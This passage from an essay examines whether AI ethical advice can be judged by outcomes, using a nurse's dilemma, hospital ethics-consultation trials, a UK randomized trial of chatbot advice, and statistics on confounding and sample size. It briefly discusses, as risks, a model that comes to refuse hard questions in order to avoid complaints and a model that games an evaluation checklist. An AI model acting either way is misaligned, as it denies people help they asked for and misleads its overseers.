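Publicity causes the opposite problem. When the manufacturer of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin withdrew it, reports of severe muscle damage increased for other drugs of the same class. A widely reported lawsuit against one chatbot could likewise prompt complaints about its competitors. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio over time and comparing the periods before and after the news. This can show that publicity had an effect, but not that the new reports are false, because some people may have realized what had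 happened to them only after the news.

The most important objection for ethical advice is that a company can avoid complaints by having its model avoid hard questions. If the model tells the nurse that it cannot comment on workplace matters, she has no advice to complain about. The restricted view partly guards against this, because complaints do not lower the model's reward and so do not automatically push it towards refusing. But if the company's staff tighten the guidelines after every cluster of complaints, they are in effect slowly training the model on complaints, and it could end up refusing anyway.

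To prevent this, investigators would have to treat a refusal as an answer that can do harm, and review samples of refusals as carefully as they review complaints. They would also need the authority to conclude that good advice led to painful results and to leave the model unchanged. The FDA reversed a caution that the evidence did not support when it asked for the suicide warning to be removed. In that case, manufacturers had an interest in selling the drugs, and trials could test the warning. But a nurse who got no answer and said nothing about the record is unlikely to file a complaint, so the company would have to look for cases like hers.

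## Choosing what to measure, and the hospital ethics trials

A company that looks for cases like the nurse's has to decide what to ask about, regardless of whether it wants the answers for training a model or only for spotting harm. In making that decision, it settles several moral questions before it has any data: whose welfare counts, what welfare consists of, how long to wait, and how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

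Such research produces what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), calls "mixed" claims. An empirical claim is mixed if it states a causal or statistical relationship and the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Nurses who report a colleague have lower wellbeing" is mixed, while "nurses who report a colleague sleep 40 minutes less" is not. A survey could test either claim, but testing the one about wellbeing requires first deciding what is good for a nurse, whereas people with opposite views on that can agree about how long she slept.

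Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, since people have good reasons to ask what makes lives go well. But she wants researchers to state the value judgements in their measures, find out whether people disagree about them and, if so, consult those affected. Otherwise people can mistake a disputed view of the good life for a technical detail of the questionnaire.

### Theories of welfare and the questions that go with them

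Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, so they would ask the nurse about her mood. The best-known objection comes from Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. A similar problem arises if the nurse's manager tells her, falsely, that the colleague is getting treatment. Her mood improves, and a hedonist has to say that she is better off for as long as she believes the lie.

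Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Questions about life satisfaction measure this better than questions about mood, but only roughly, because her answer depends on what she believes. If a nurse wants her patients to be safe and wrongly thinks they are, she may report high satisfaction even though her desire is unmet. Desire theorists also have to say which desires count. Parfit imagines someone who meets a sick stranger, hopes he recovers and never hears of him again. If he does recover, her desire is fulfilled, but her life seems no better for it. The nurse's wish that a patient get pain relief might be like this, or it might be central to the life she wants to lead.

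According to objective list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. A developer using a list like Railton's, which includes knowledge and respect, would look at facts about the nurse's life, such as whether she knows what became of the colleague and whether she still has friends on the ward. The usual objection is that someone other than the person herself decides what is on the list.

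These theories can lead to opposite advice from the same data. Suppose a company follows two large groups of nurses who found a false record. One group reported it, the other stayed silent, and the groups are otherwise alike. Each nurse answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| Question | Reported, 3 months | Silent, 3 months | Reported, 12 months | Silent, 12 months |
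|---|---|---|---|---|
| How happy did you feel yesterday? | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| How satisfied are you with your life? | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Did you act as you believe you should? | 8.3 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

A company that used mood as its measure would have its model recommend silence. If it used life satisfaction, the model would recommend silence based on the three-month survey and reporting based on the one-year survey. The company would also have to decide how to combine satisfaction over time. If satisfaction changed steadily between the two surveys, nurses who stayed silent would average 0.1 points higher over those nine months, even though nurses who reported were more satisfied by the end.

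Asking all three questions doesn't avoid the choice, because someone has to combine the answers. Let $w$ be the weight on the last question, and split the rest equally between the other two. At three months, the lead of reporting over silence is

$$(1-w)\times\frac{(5.2-6.6)+(5.9-6.7)}{2}+w\,(8.3-4.9)=-1.1+4.5w$$

Reporting therefore scores best if the last question's weight is more than about 24%. The nurses' answers can't determine whether that weight should be 20% or 30%.

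The last question also may not measure welfare at all. An objective list might include integrity, and most people want to act well, so there is a case for counting it. But a person can do the right thing and be worse off for it, and a score that counted her sense of having done right as a benefit would hide some of that loss. Her answer may also just reflect the model's advice about her duty.

### Whose welfare, and how to add it up

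Suppose the company could measure everyone the nurse's decision affects, and put all their results on one scale. These figures are also invented.

| | Nurse | Colleague | Patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| Stay silent | 7 | 8 | 3 | 18 |

Silence produces the higher total. If the company gives priority to whoever ends up worst off, reporting is better, because the lowest score is the colleague's 4 under reporting and the patient's 3 under silence. If it leaves out the colleague because a thief has no claim to be spared the consequences, reporting scores higher, 13 to 10. If it surveys only the staff, silence scores higher, 15 to 10, though few people would defend that choice once they saw that it left out the patient.

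Adding the scores assumes that a nurse's 6 means the same as a patient's 6, and that a step from 3 to 4 matters as much as a step from 7 to 8. Researchers can gather some evidence about how people use a scale. But two people who agree on every score may still disagree about whether it is more important to help someone at 3 than someone at 7, because that is a question about fairness.

### Whether measurement commits anyone to consequentialism

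All these choices involve values, but whether someone who measures outcomes is a consequentialist depends on how they use the measurements.

A developer might survey nurses only to learn what happens to those who report. If their satisfaction falls, she could change the model to warn later nurses and tell them where to find support, without changing its advice on whether to report. She would be assuming that nurses' satisfaction is worth knowing about, and even Kant gave happiness that much importance.

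A developer can also treat the fall in satisfaction as one reason against reporting, which the patients' claims and the nurse's professional promises may outweigh. Ross would use the survey this way. A large enough fall could change the model's advice, but the developer would still not be a consequentialist, because she thinks promises matter apart from the value of keeping them.

A developer commits to consequentialism when she treats the outcome as the whole standard, so that advice is right whenever it scores best. One test is whether she would call two options equally right if they gave everyone the same scores but one required the nurse to break a promise. If she would, she has accepted more than consequentialism, because she also assumes that the scores capture everything valuable about the results. Railton, for example, has a longer list of goods and would reject a standard that consisted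 only of life satisfaction.

Companies could still end up in this position without choosing it. If a single welfare score is the only way staff can compare two versions of a model, they will probably release the higher-scoring one, whatever they believe about promises.

### The 2003 trial of ethics consultation

Hospitals have already faced these choices in evaluating human advisers. Many have a clinical ethics service, in which a consultant or committee helps when patients, families and staff disagree about what they should do. Researchers have tested these services in randomized trials, which are the closest precedent for judging ethical advice by its results.

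Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003. It included 551 patients in the intensive care units of seven US hospitals whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values. In some cases the staff disagreed about whether to continue aggressive treatment or just keep the patient comfortable. In others, relatives wanted treatment that someone on the team considered futile.

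*Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty, 2003) describes how nurses on their rounds identified patients for the trial and a computer assigned 278 of them to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care. If the treating physician agreed, the consultant identified the ethical problem, set out options for the people involved, offered a follow-up meeting and wrote a note in the patient's chart. Several weeks later, researchers interviewed staff and either the patient or a surrogate who made decisions on the patient's behalf.

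According to AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, which supported the trial, the consultants explained the issues in plain ethical terms and drew on hospital policy, published guidance and case law. They also considered what the patient was known or likely to want. They helped people carry out decisions they agreed on and looked for ways to resolve disputes.

The main results concerned patients who died before leaving hospital:

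| Average days, among patients who died | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Receiving artificial nutrition or fluids | 7.36 | 8.38 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for nutrition and fluids. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports no significant differences between the groups among patients who survived. Of the physicians, nurses, patients and surrogates, 87% agreed that the service had helped to address the conflict. *Dissatisfaction with Ethics Consultations* (2006), a follow-up to the trial, reports favourable reviews from 80% of surrogates, compared with more than 90% of physicians and nurses.

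Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group received a consultation. In the usual care group, 77 of the 273 patients also received one, because staff could still request it. Schneiderman and colleagues compared patients by the group the computer had assigned them to, which keeps the comparison fair. Nanavaty thought that so much crossover made it hard to tell whether the consultations had caused the difference. But crossover would usually make a real effect look smaller, so this objection is weaker than the ones about what the researchers chose to count.

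### Why fewer days before death counted as a benefit

Schneiderman and colleagues hoped to reduce "nonbeneficial" treatment, which they defined as life-prolonging treatment for patients who did not survive to leave hospital. Intensive care is uncomfortable, and its usual purpose is to get patients through an illness alive. If a patient dies anyway, the extra days on a ventilator have failed in that purpose and may have made dying worse. According to AHRQ, Schneiderman hoped that a consultation could redirect care from futile efforts to a comfortable and dignified death.

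The researchers found that patients who died spent 1.44 fewer days in intensive care. To conclude from this that "consultation reduced nonbeneficial treatment," a reader has to accept that those days were of no value to the patients who lost them. That value judgment makes the conclusion, unlike the measured result, a mixed claim in Alexandrova's terms.

Bell, Salis and colleagues dispute that step in *Clinical ethics consultations* (2022). They argue that what counts as a benefit depends on the patient's own values and circumstances, and give the example of a patient who wants to stay on a ventilator until a grandchild is born. The clinical team might see this as a poor use of resources, but a good consultation could well end with a recommendation to continue treatment until then. Under the measure used in 2003, each of those days would count against the ethicist. Nanavaty, a critical care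 physician, makes a similar point by quoting the mother of a dying young woman, who asked, "We know she is dying. What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

The definition also depends on which patients died, which staff could not know during treatment. Some treatment that later counted as nonbeneficial may therefore have been a reasonable attempt to save a life.

Counting days only among patients who died creates a statistical problem as well. Suppose that, out of 100 patients in usual care, 58 die after an average of 12 days. In a second group of 100, consultants persuade families to stop treatment too early. The same 58 patients die after 12 days, and five who would have lived die after three. The average among those who died is now

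$$\frac{58\times12+5\times3}{63}\approx11.3\text{ days}$$

The measure has improved, although the consultants spared nobody any useless treatment and cost five people their lives.

Schneiderman and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing deaths. In the consultation group, 173 patients (63%) died, compared with 156 (57.8%) in usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant. AHRQ took this as an answer to the fear that ethics consultation is a cover for "pulling the plug". Nanavaty was less reassured, because a larger trial might have shown that a gap of that size was real. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths with consultation to about 13 points more. The trial therefore gives little support to the fear but doesn't rule it out.

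Even a real increase in deaths would not show whether the consultants' advice was right. If they had discovered that some patients never wanted a ventilator, and doctors then respected those wishes, more patients would have died in hospital, but the advice might still have been right. The same increase would be appalling if the consultants had worn down reluctant families.

### The argument about cost

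Shorter stays also save money. According to AHRQ's *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients*, hospital costs for patients who died averaged $24,938 in the consultation group and $30,184 in usual care. The researchers estimated that a hospital with 40 intensive care beds could save $157,380 in treatment costs. A table in Bell and colleagues' review lists an estimated cost of $150,000 a year to run the consultation service. That leaves a net saving of about $7,000, which a small rise in the ethicist's pay would eliminate.

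Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, report that other researchers object to judging ethicists by cost at all, because saving money isn't a goal of consultation. An ethicist whose job depends on savings also has an incentive to favour stopping treatment, and families who know this would have reason to distrust her. The same would be true of an AI system that a hospital bought to reduce its bills.

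Cost still matters morally, because money and beds that go to one patient aren't available to another. A consequentialist would count those other patients, and a non-consequentialist can also treat cost as one consideration when a hospital allocates scarce beds. The objection is strongest against using savings to judge whether an ethicist gave good advice in a particular dispute.

### Taiwan and California

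Chen and colleagues wanted an outcome closer to what ethicists try to achieve. They ran their trial in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital, with 62 patients whose doctors or nurses had asked for an ethics consultation. They randomly assigned 33 patients to receive a consultation and 29 to usual care, which could include family meetings and help from social workers. The main new outcome was whether people reached a consensus about the goal of the patient's care.

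Chen and colleagues recorded a consensus in 28 of the 33 consultation cases (85%) and only seven of the 29 usual-care cases (24%), but they defined consensus differently for the two groups. In usual care, the family and the healthcare team had to agree on an option. In the consultation group, someone only had to follow one of the morally acceptable options the consultant had suggested. A case in which the doctors took the consultant's advice over a family's protests could therefore count as a consensus. The information also came only from staff, who knew which patients had received a consultation.

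Stays were also much shorter in the consultation group. After the conflict arose, the median patient in that group spent another 6 days in intensive care, compared with 20 in usual care. The median total hospital stay differed by 45 days (25 compared with 70), but the median hospital stay after the conflict differed by only 14 (7 compared with 21). Medians don't subtract exactly, but these figures suggest that many usual-care patients had already been in hospital for longer when the conflict arose, which a later consultation can't explain. With so few patients, chance could have produced this imbalance.

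The 384-patient trial at California Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco tested a different service. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, including Schneiderman, brought in a bioethicist for every patient in the intervention group who had been in intensive care for at least five days, without waiting for anyone to report a conflict. The ethicist followed nine steps to look for open or hidden disagreements and address them.

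This time the consultations made no detectable difference. Patients who died had typically spent 11 days in intensive care in both groups, and 23 days in hospital with the ethicist compared with 21 without. Ventilation, artificial nutrition and costs were also about the same. Many of these patients may have had no dispute for an ethicist to resolve, or the benefit in 2003 may have been smaller than it appeared. The trial can't separate these explanations. It shows that the service didn't reduce the outcomes the researchers chose to measure, but not that the ethicist gave bad advice.

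In one trial of this kind of service, staff and patients differed in how they rated the patient's care. Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), in the Cochrane systematic review *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, report the share of each group that gave the care one of the top two ratings out of five. Among doctors and nurses, it was 86.1% with the ethicist and 81.4% without. Among patients and their surrogates, it was 74.8% with the ethicist and 83.6% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the service pleased staff or displeased patients and surrogates. But if both differences were real, a hospital's decision to keep the ethicist could depend on which group it surveyed.

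The Cochrane review found only four randomized trials, with 1,165 patients in total, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for both outcomes it could assess. The reviewers had considered patients' quality of life, their involvement in decisions, and moral distress (the distress of people who feel unable to do what they believe is right) among the most important outcomes, but none of the trials reported any of them.

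### What ethicists would count instead

Chen and colleagues list four outcomes that earlier researchers had proposed for ethics consultation: ethicality, satisfaction, education and the resolution of conflicts. They add that nobody had reported an instrument to measure ethicality. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, they explain, because a family or doctor may judge a consultation by whether it favoured their side, regardless of its quality.

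McClimans, Pressgrove and Campbell (2019), in *Objectives and outcomes of clinical ethics services*, surveyed US medical ethicists in three rounds to see which outcomes they could agree on. At least 51% agreement was enough for five:

- ethical justification
- transformation of the institution
- improved quality of life
- principled consensus
- satisfaction with the service's expertise

Neither days in intensive care nor cost is among them. No outcome reached 70% agreement, the level the researchers counted as high, but seven broader objectives did, including improving the moral quality of a decision.

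The preference for ethical justification is reasonable, but it doesn't help an AI company much. Somebody has to judge whether a decision was ethically justified, and the company turned to outcomes because it lacked an agreed standard for such judgements. Hospitals face the same difficulty. Dr Brody, a member of a hospital ethics committee, told American Medical News (2008) that testing consultants assumes "a yardstick of what counts as a successful resolution", which his committee did not claim to have.

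Researchers have no agreed measure of ethics consultation, so they have measured many different things. Bell and colleagues found 48 studies and sorted their outcomes into five groups. The quality of the service was measured in 31 studies, the process of consultation in 23, and clinical factors in 19. Only five studies measured resources such as costs and length of stay. The fifth group was personal effects, such as greater confidence or less distress among staff. Few studies used validated measures, and even "usefulness", the most common aspect of quality, had no consistent meaning across studies.

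Most respondents were healthcare professionals, and very few studies asked patients or families. Both studies that measured moral distress measured it only in staff. Convenience may be part of the reason, since staff are easy to find afterwards and patients in intensive care often die. But a service that mainly asks its colleagues will mostly learn what they value. Alexandrova asks researchers to state the value judgements behind their goals and design, but Schildmann, Molewijk and colleagues (2013) observe in *Evaluation of clinical ethics support services and its normativity* that few evaluation studies do.

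Part of the disagreement is about the ethicist's job. Haltaufderheide, Nadolny and colleagues (2021), in *Does it work what clinical ethicists do*, argue that a consultant's tasks depend largely on the idea of ethics behind the service, and that evaluators should focus on outcomes the consultant can influence. If the task is to help people in a dispute understand each other, researchers can ask them whether they do. If the task is to tell them what is right, their agreement is much weaker evidence of success, because they may all agree on something wrong. An AI company would also have to decide whether its model should give the nurse a verdict or help her reach her own.

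Some ethicists would evaluate the consultation itself rather than its outcomes. Ellen Fox, who advises organizations on ethics services, told Relias Media that "outcomes may not be the best thing to evaluate", partly because measuring them well takes a lot of money and expertise. In Relias Media's *How Effective Is Ethics?*, the physician and ethicist Cheyn Onarecker suggests asking whether a consultation was prompt and fair, whether everyone with an interest in the case was heard, and whether the recommendations were consistent with recognized ethical standards.

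A developer could apply similar questions to the nurse's conversation without waiting three months. Did the model ask how she knew that the record was false? Did it consider an innocent explanation, or mention the patients, who were not there to speak for themselves? These checks would catch some bad advice before anyone acted on it. But a model can learn to satisfy a checklist without judging any better, which is the problem De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had when they trained a model on its own arguments. The criterion "consistent with recognized ethical standards" also assumes that those standards are right, so it can't detect errors in them.

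Bell and colleagues think outcomes can still be useful when people disagree about values. They argue that an outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or means avoiding something that patients and clinicians both consider bad, such as pain. They want patients, families and staff to agree on a set of core outcomes and record where they disagree. A company that advises nurses could likewise start by asking patients whether they received their pain relief. Hedonists, desire theorists and defenders of objective lists could all use the answer, though they could not determine from it whether the nurse should have spoken to her colleague first.

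## Whether a change in wellbeing can be traced to the advice

Nobody can observe how the nurse would have fared if the model had given her different advice, so researchers compare groups. If researchers assign the advice at random and the groups are large, nurses in each group will on average have similar managers, friends and troubles at home. A later difference between the groups is then probably due to the advice.

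### The UK trial of personal advice

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomized trial there with a broadly representative sample of UK adults. The first version covered 2,302 people and worked like this:

1. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, health, sleep, work and social life. They chose to focus on health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about that subject.
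2. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions.
3. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, for 20 minutes. In eight conditions they discussed a personal problem. These conditions covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked about a hobby or interest.
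4. Participants repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation.
5. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them came back, answered the questionnaires again and said whether they had followed the advice.

A version from August 2026 covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Japanese columnist Yamashita (山下, 2026), in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, reports that between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who talked about hobbies. In the first version, the figures were 75.6% and 59.5%.

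The advice had no detectable lasting effect on wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into one score and measured how much it changed. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were 0.09 points worse off than the hobby group (95% interval: 0.15 to 0.03 worse). At follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (95% interval: 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). According to Yamashita, the larger version also had an early gap that disappeared within weeks.

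Wellbeing rose for a short time both in people who discussed problems and in people who discussed hobbies. A company that surveyed only the first group, before and after they talked, might have credited its advice with the improvement. It might also have blamed the advice when roughly 6% to 8% of participants later had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. But that rate was about the same in every condition, including the hobby one, so there is no sign that the advice was responsible.

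The trial tested personal advice in general, not ethical verdicts. Our nurse could have raised her question under careers, but most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, and nobody assessed whether the model was right about what they owed other people. The result is also an average over many pieces of advice. If half had helped people slightly and the other half had harmed them slightly, the average could have been close to zero.

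### Why people who followed the advice did better

Among people who discussed a problem, those who followed the advice had gained 0.11 points more by the follow-up than those who did not (interval 0.06 to 0.15). A company with only this comparison could easily conclude that its model was making people happier.

In the hobby group, however, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also gained more than those who did not, by 0.17 points (0.06 to 0.28). So following advice about a personal problem had no special benefit. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway, which would confound the comparison. Some participants may also have said that they followed the advice and felt better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Or acting on almost any suggestion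 may do people good, in which case part of the gain is real but has little to do with what the advice said.

Confounding can produce a large difference in wellbeing even when following the advice has no effect. Suppose 200 nurses get the same advice to report a colleague, half of them on wards with a supportive manager and half on wards with a hostile one, and that reporting has no effect on wellbeing.

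| Manager | Nurses who report | Nurses who stay silent | Average wellbeing either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 80 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Hostile | 30 | 70 | 5.5 |

The averages for nurses who report and nurses who stay silent are

$$\frac{80\times7.5+30\times5.5}{110}\approx6.95\qquad\qquad\frac{20\times7.5+70\times5.5}{90}\approx5.94$$

Nurses who report score one point higher on wellbeing, but only because more of them have good managers. If reporting lowered each reporter's score by half a point, reporters would still score half a point higher than other nurses. A company that trained its model on this comparison would then reward advice to report, even though reporting made nurses worse off.

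If the company asks about managers, it can compare nurses on similar wards, and the false difference disappears. But it can't adjust for things it hasn't measured, such as a nurse's courage or how sure she is that the record is false. The severity of the problem is another likely confounder. In the UK trial, people who rated their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, though 62% of them still did. People with very severe problems may well fare worse whatever they do, which would make following the advice look better than it is.

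### What each study compares

Random assignment removes confounding between the groups that researchers assign. What they can then conclude depends on how those groups differ.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a wellbeing app called Flourish, which includes an AI chatbot, on 486 students at three US institutions. Half got the app and the rest went on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people) higher on positive feelings. That is a much better result than in the UK trial, but a waiting list is an easier comparison to beat, because students on it get no attention and have no reason to expect to feel better. The researchers, several of whom have ties to the company behind the app, accept that general engagement could explain some of the effect. If the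 UK trial had used a waiting list, it could not have distinguished the effect of advice from the effect of a pleasant chat.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The 14-day group became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This later figure is less reliable because 76% of the 14-day group answered the last survey but only 66% of the control group did, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who answered.

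This trial compares having an AI assistant with not having one, and does not test any particular advice. Only 3.2% of the conversations participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. If the nurse felt lonelier after weeks of consulting a chatbot, it might be because she had stopped talking to her friends, and she might have felt just as lonely even if every answer had been excellent. The participants were also people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who depend on it most may not have taken part.

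*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the comparison a developer would make between two versions of a model. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Participants' views of the chatbot, such as how useful it was and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days, but mainly because they kept using it rather than because it was personalized. Without the first group, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of repeated use for the effect of personalization. The researchers also set the topic each day, so participants did not necessarily discuss a decision they actually faced.

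Surveys without random assignment can cover people's ordinary use of AI, but their results are open to confounding. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing. Only 37.1% of the users answered both surveys, so the researchers estimated who was likely to drop out and adjusted the results. This addresses the missing answers, but it can't show whether the chatbot caused the unhappiness, because people whose lives are getting worse may turn to a chatbot for company.

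| Study | What differed between the groups | What a difference could be due to |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Talking about a problem or a hobby | The subject of the conversation and the advice that came with it |
| Cachia and colleagues | An app or a waiting list | Anything about having the app, including attention and hope |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Losing access to AI for any purpose |
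| Akbulut and colleagues | What the chatbot knew about the user | Personalization |
| *Living with AI Companions* | How much people chose to use chatbots | Chatbot use, or whatever led people to it |

No study in the table gave people different answers to the same moral question. To find out whether "report her" is worse advice than "ask her first", a company would have to give some nurses the first answer and others the second, and it would need a large number of nurses.

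### How many people a trial needs

Suppose two groups of $n$ people each get different advice, and the true difference in their average wellbeing is $d$ standard deviations. If someone repeated the trial many times, chance would make the measured difference vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, known as the standard error. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to pass this test, the true difference has to be larger still, by 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in total. Therefore

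$$d=2.80\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad n=\frac{2\times2.80^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| True difference, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 175 |
| 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |

Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30. This is more than the number in the table because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting that difference and allowed for testing several outcomes at once.

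The smaller differences in the table are realistic. In the UK trial, letting the model see personal details raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 points (interval 0.01 to 0.08). If a point on that scale is about one standard deviation, as is usual for scores of this type, a company would need about 12,600 people, split between two groups, to detect a similar effect. The trial's main comparison had an interval of −0.07 to 0.04, which doesn't rule out a lasting harm of 0.05 or a lasting benefit of 0.02.

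An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations can include serious harm to a few people. Suppose one standard deviation is two points on the 0-to-10 scale, so that the nurse's fall from 7 to 4 is 1.5 standard deviations. If the advice did this to one nurse in 75 and had no effect on the others, the average would fall by 0.02. A company could miss a fall this small even in a trial with thousands of participants, which is one reason to count severe declines separately, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

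Measuring people before the conversation reduces the number of people the company needs. If their earlier scores have a correlation of $r$ with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier scores multiplies the number needed by $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, so the company needs about 2,300 people per group instead of 6,300, or 14,000 instead of 39,000. But this means giving the nurse a questionnaire before she gets an answer to an urgent question.

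Non-response, however, increases the number of users the company must invite. Two groups of 39,000 require 78,000 completed questionnaires, and if 37% of users answered, as in the Character.AI survey, the company would have to invite about 210,000. Even in Anthropic's sample of a million conversations, only about 60,000 people wanted to know what to do in their own lives, and presumably few of them had found a falsified drug record. The company could pool many kinds of dilemma to reach the number, but it would then again have an average over many kinds of advice and would not know which of them to change.

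### Randomizing the answer

Suppose the company does have enough nurses. Its model advises half of those who find a false record to report it in writing, and the other half to ask the colleague about it first. In the first group 45% report the record, compared with 20% in the second. Three months later, the first group's average wellbeing is 0.05 standard deviations lower than the second group's.

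The company should compare whole groups, as Schneiderman and colleagues did in the 2003 hospital trial. Including the nurses who ignored the advice keeps confounding from returning, so −0.05 is a fair estimate of the effect of giving one piece of advice rather than the other.

It is not the effect of reporting, since most nurses would have done the same thing in either group:

| How the nurse responds | Share of nurses | Contribution to the difference |
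|---|---|---|
| Reports whichever advice she gets | 20% | None, since she acts the same way |
| Reports only if the model advises it | 25% | The whole effect of reporting |
| Stays silent whichever advice she gets | 55% | None, since she acts the same way |

The entire difference has to come from the 25% whom the advice moved. The effect of reporting on each of them is therefore

$$\frac{-0.05}{0.45-0.20}=-0.20\text{ standard deviations}$$

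Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. It makes it possible to estimate the effect of an action that nobody can assign, using advice that somebody can. It requires several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides which advice a nurse gets.
- The advice changes what some nurses do.
- No nurse does the opposite of what the model says because the model says it.
- The advice affects a nurse's wellbeing only by changing whether she reports.
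- The advice one nurse gets does not affect how another nurse fares. Two nurses on the same ward could break this assumption.

Ethical advice is especially likely to affect wellbeing directly. If the model tells a nurse that she has a duty to report and she stays silent, she may feel guilt that she would not have felt if it had told her to talk to the colleague. Suppose this lowers the wellbeing of the 55% who stay silent either way by 0.05 standard deviations each. Their guilt then accounts for $0.55\times0.05=0.0275$ of the total difference, which leaves 0.0225 for the nurses who reported because of the advice. The effect of reporting on them is $-0.0225/0.25=-0.09$, less than half the original estimate. The company can't tell from the averages whether the advice lowered wellbeing only through reporting or also through guilt.

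Real figures from the UK trial show how badly the method can go wrong. When the model could see people's personal details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at follow-up rose by 0.05. If the personal details had affected wellbeing only by persuading more people to follow the advice, then following it would have improved each persuaded person's wellbeing by

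$$\frac{0.05}{0.777-0.736}\approx1.2\text{ points}$$

That is about eleven times the gap between people who followed the advice and people who did not, which is hardly credible for a single 20-minute conversation. Both figures in the fraction are uncertain, so the true ratio could be far smaller. But it seems more likely that the assumption is false and that personal details improved the conversation itself, for example by making people feel understood. Luettgau and colleagues similarly suggest that personal details offset the discomfort of discussing a problem.

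The method also fails if advice doesn't change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They thought the chatbot was more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Estimating the effect of donating on wellbeing from this experiment would therefore mean dividing by the difference in donations, which was close to zero.

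Given this result, the high share of people in the UK trial who said they had followed the advice may include some who were already planning to do the same thing, as our nurse might have been. Donations are closer to ethics than most of the problems in the UK trial, and Maier and colleagues looked at what people did rather than what they said they had done. But they studied only one kind of decision, and people may be more open to advice when they don't know what to do.

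The reasons in a model's advice may matter more than the verdict. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad. A company could therefore influence more nurses' decisions by varying the quality of the reasons, but it would have to give some nurses bad reasons on purpose.

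### Whether it is permissible to randomize ethical advice

Luettgau and colleagues varied the style of the advice but did not choose what it should recommend. Participants gave written consent, knew that the advice came from a language model, and were told to treat it with caution. A second model checked every reply and blocked any that seemed harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants in the first version would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The researchers did not vary how serious people's problems were or how much was at stake in the advice, which they say would be "ethically very challenging".

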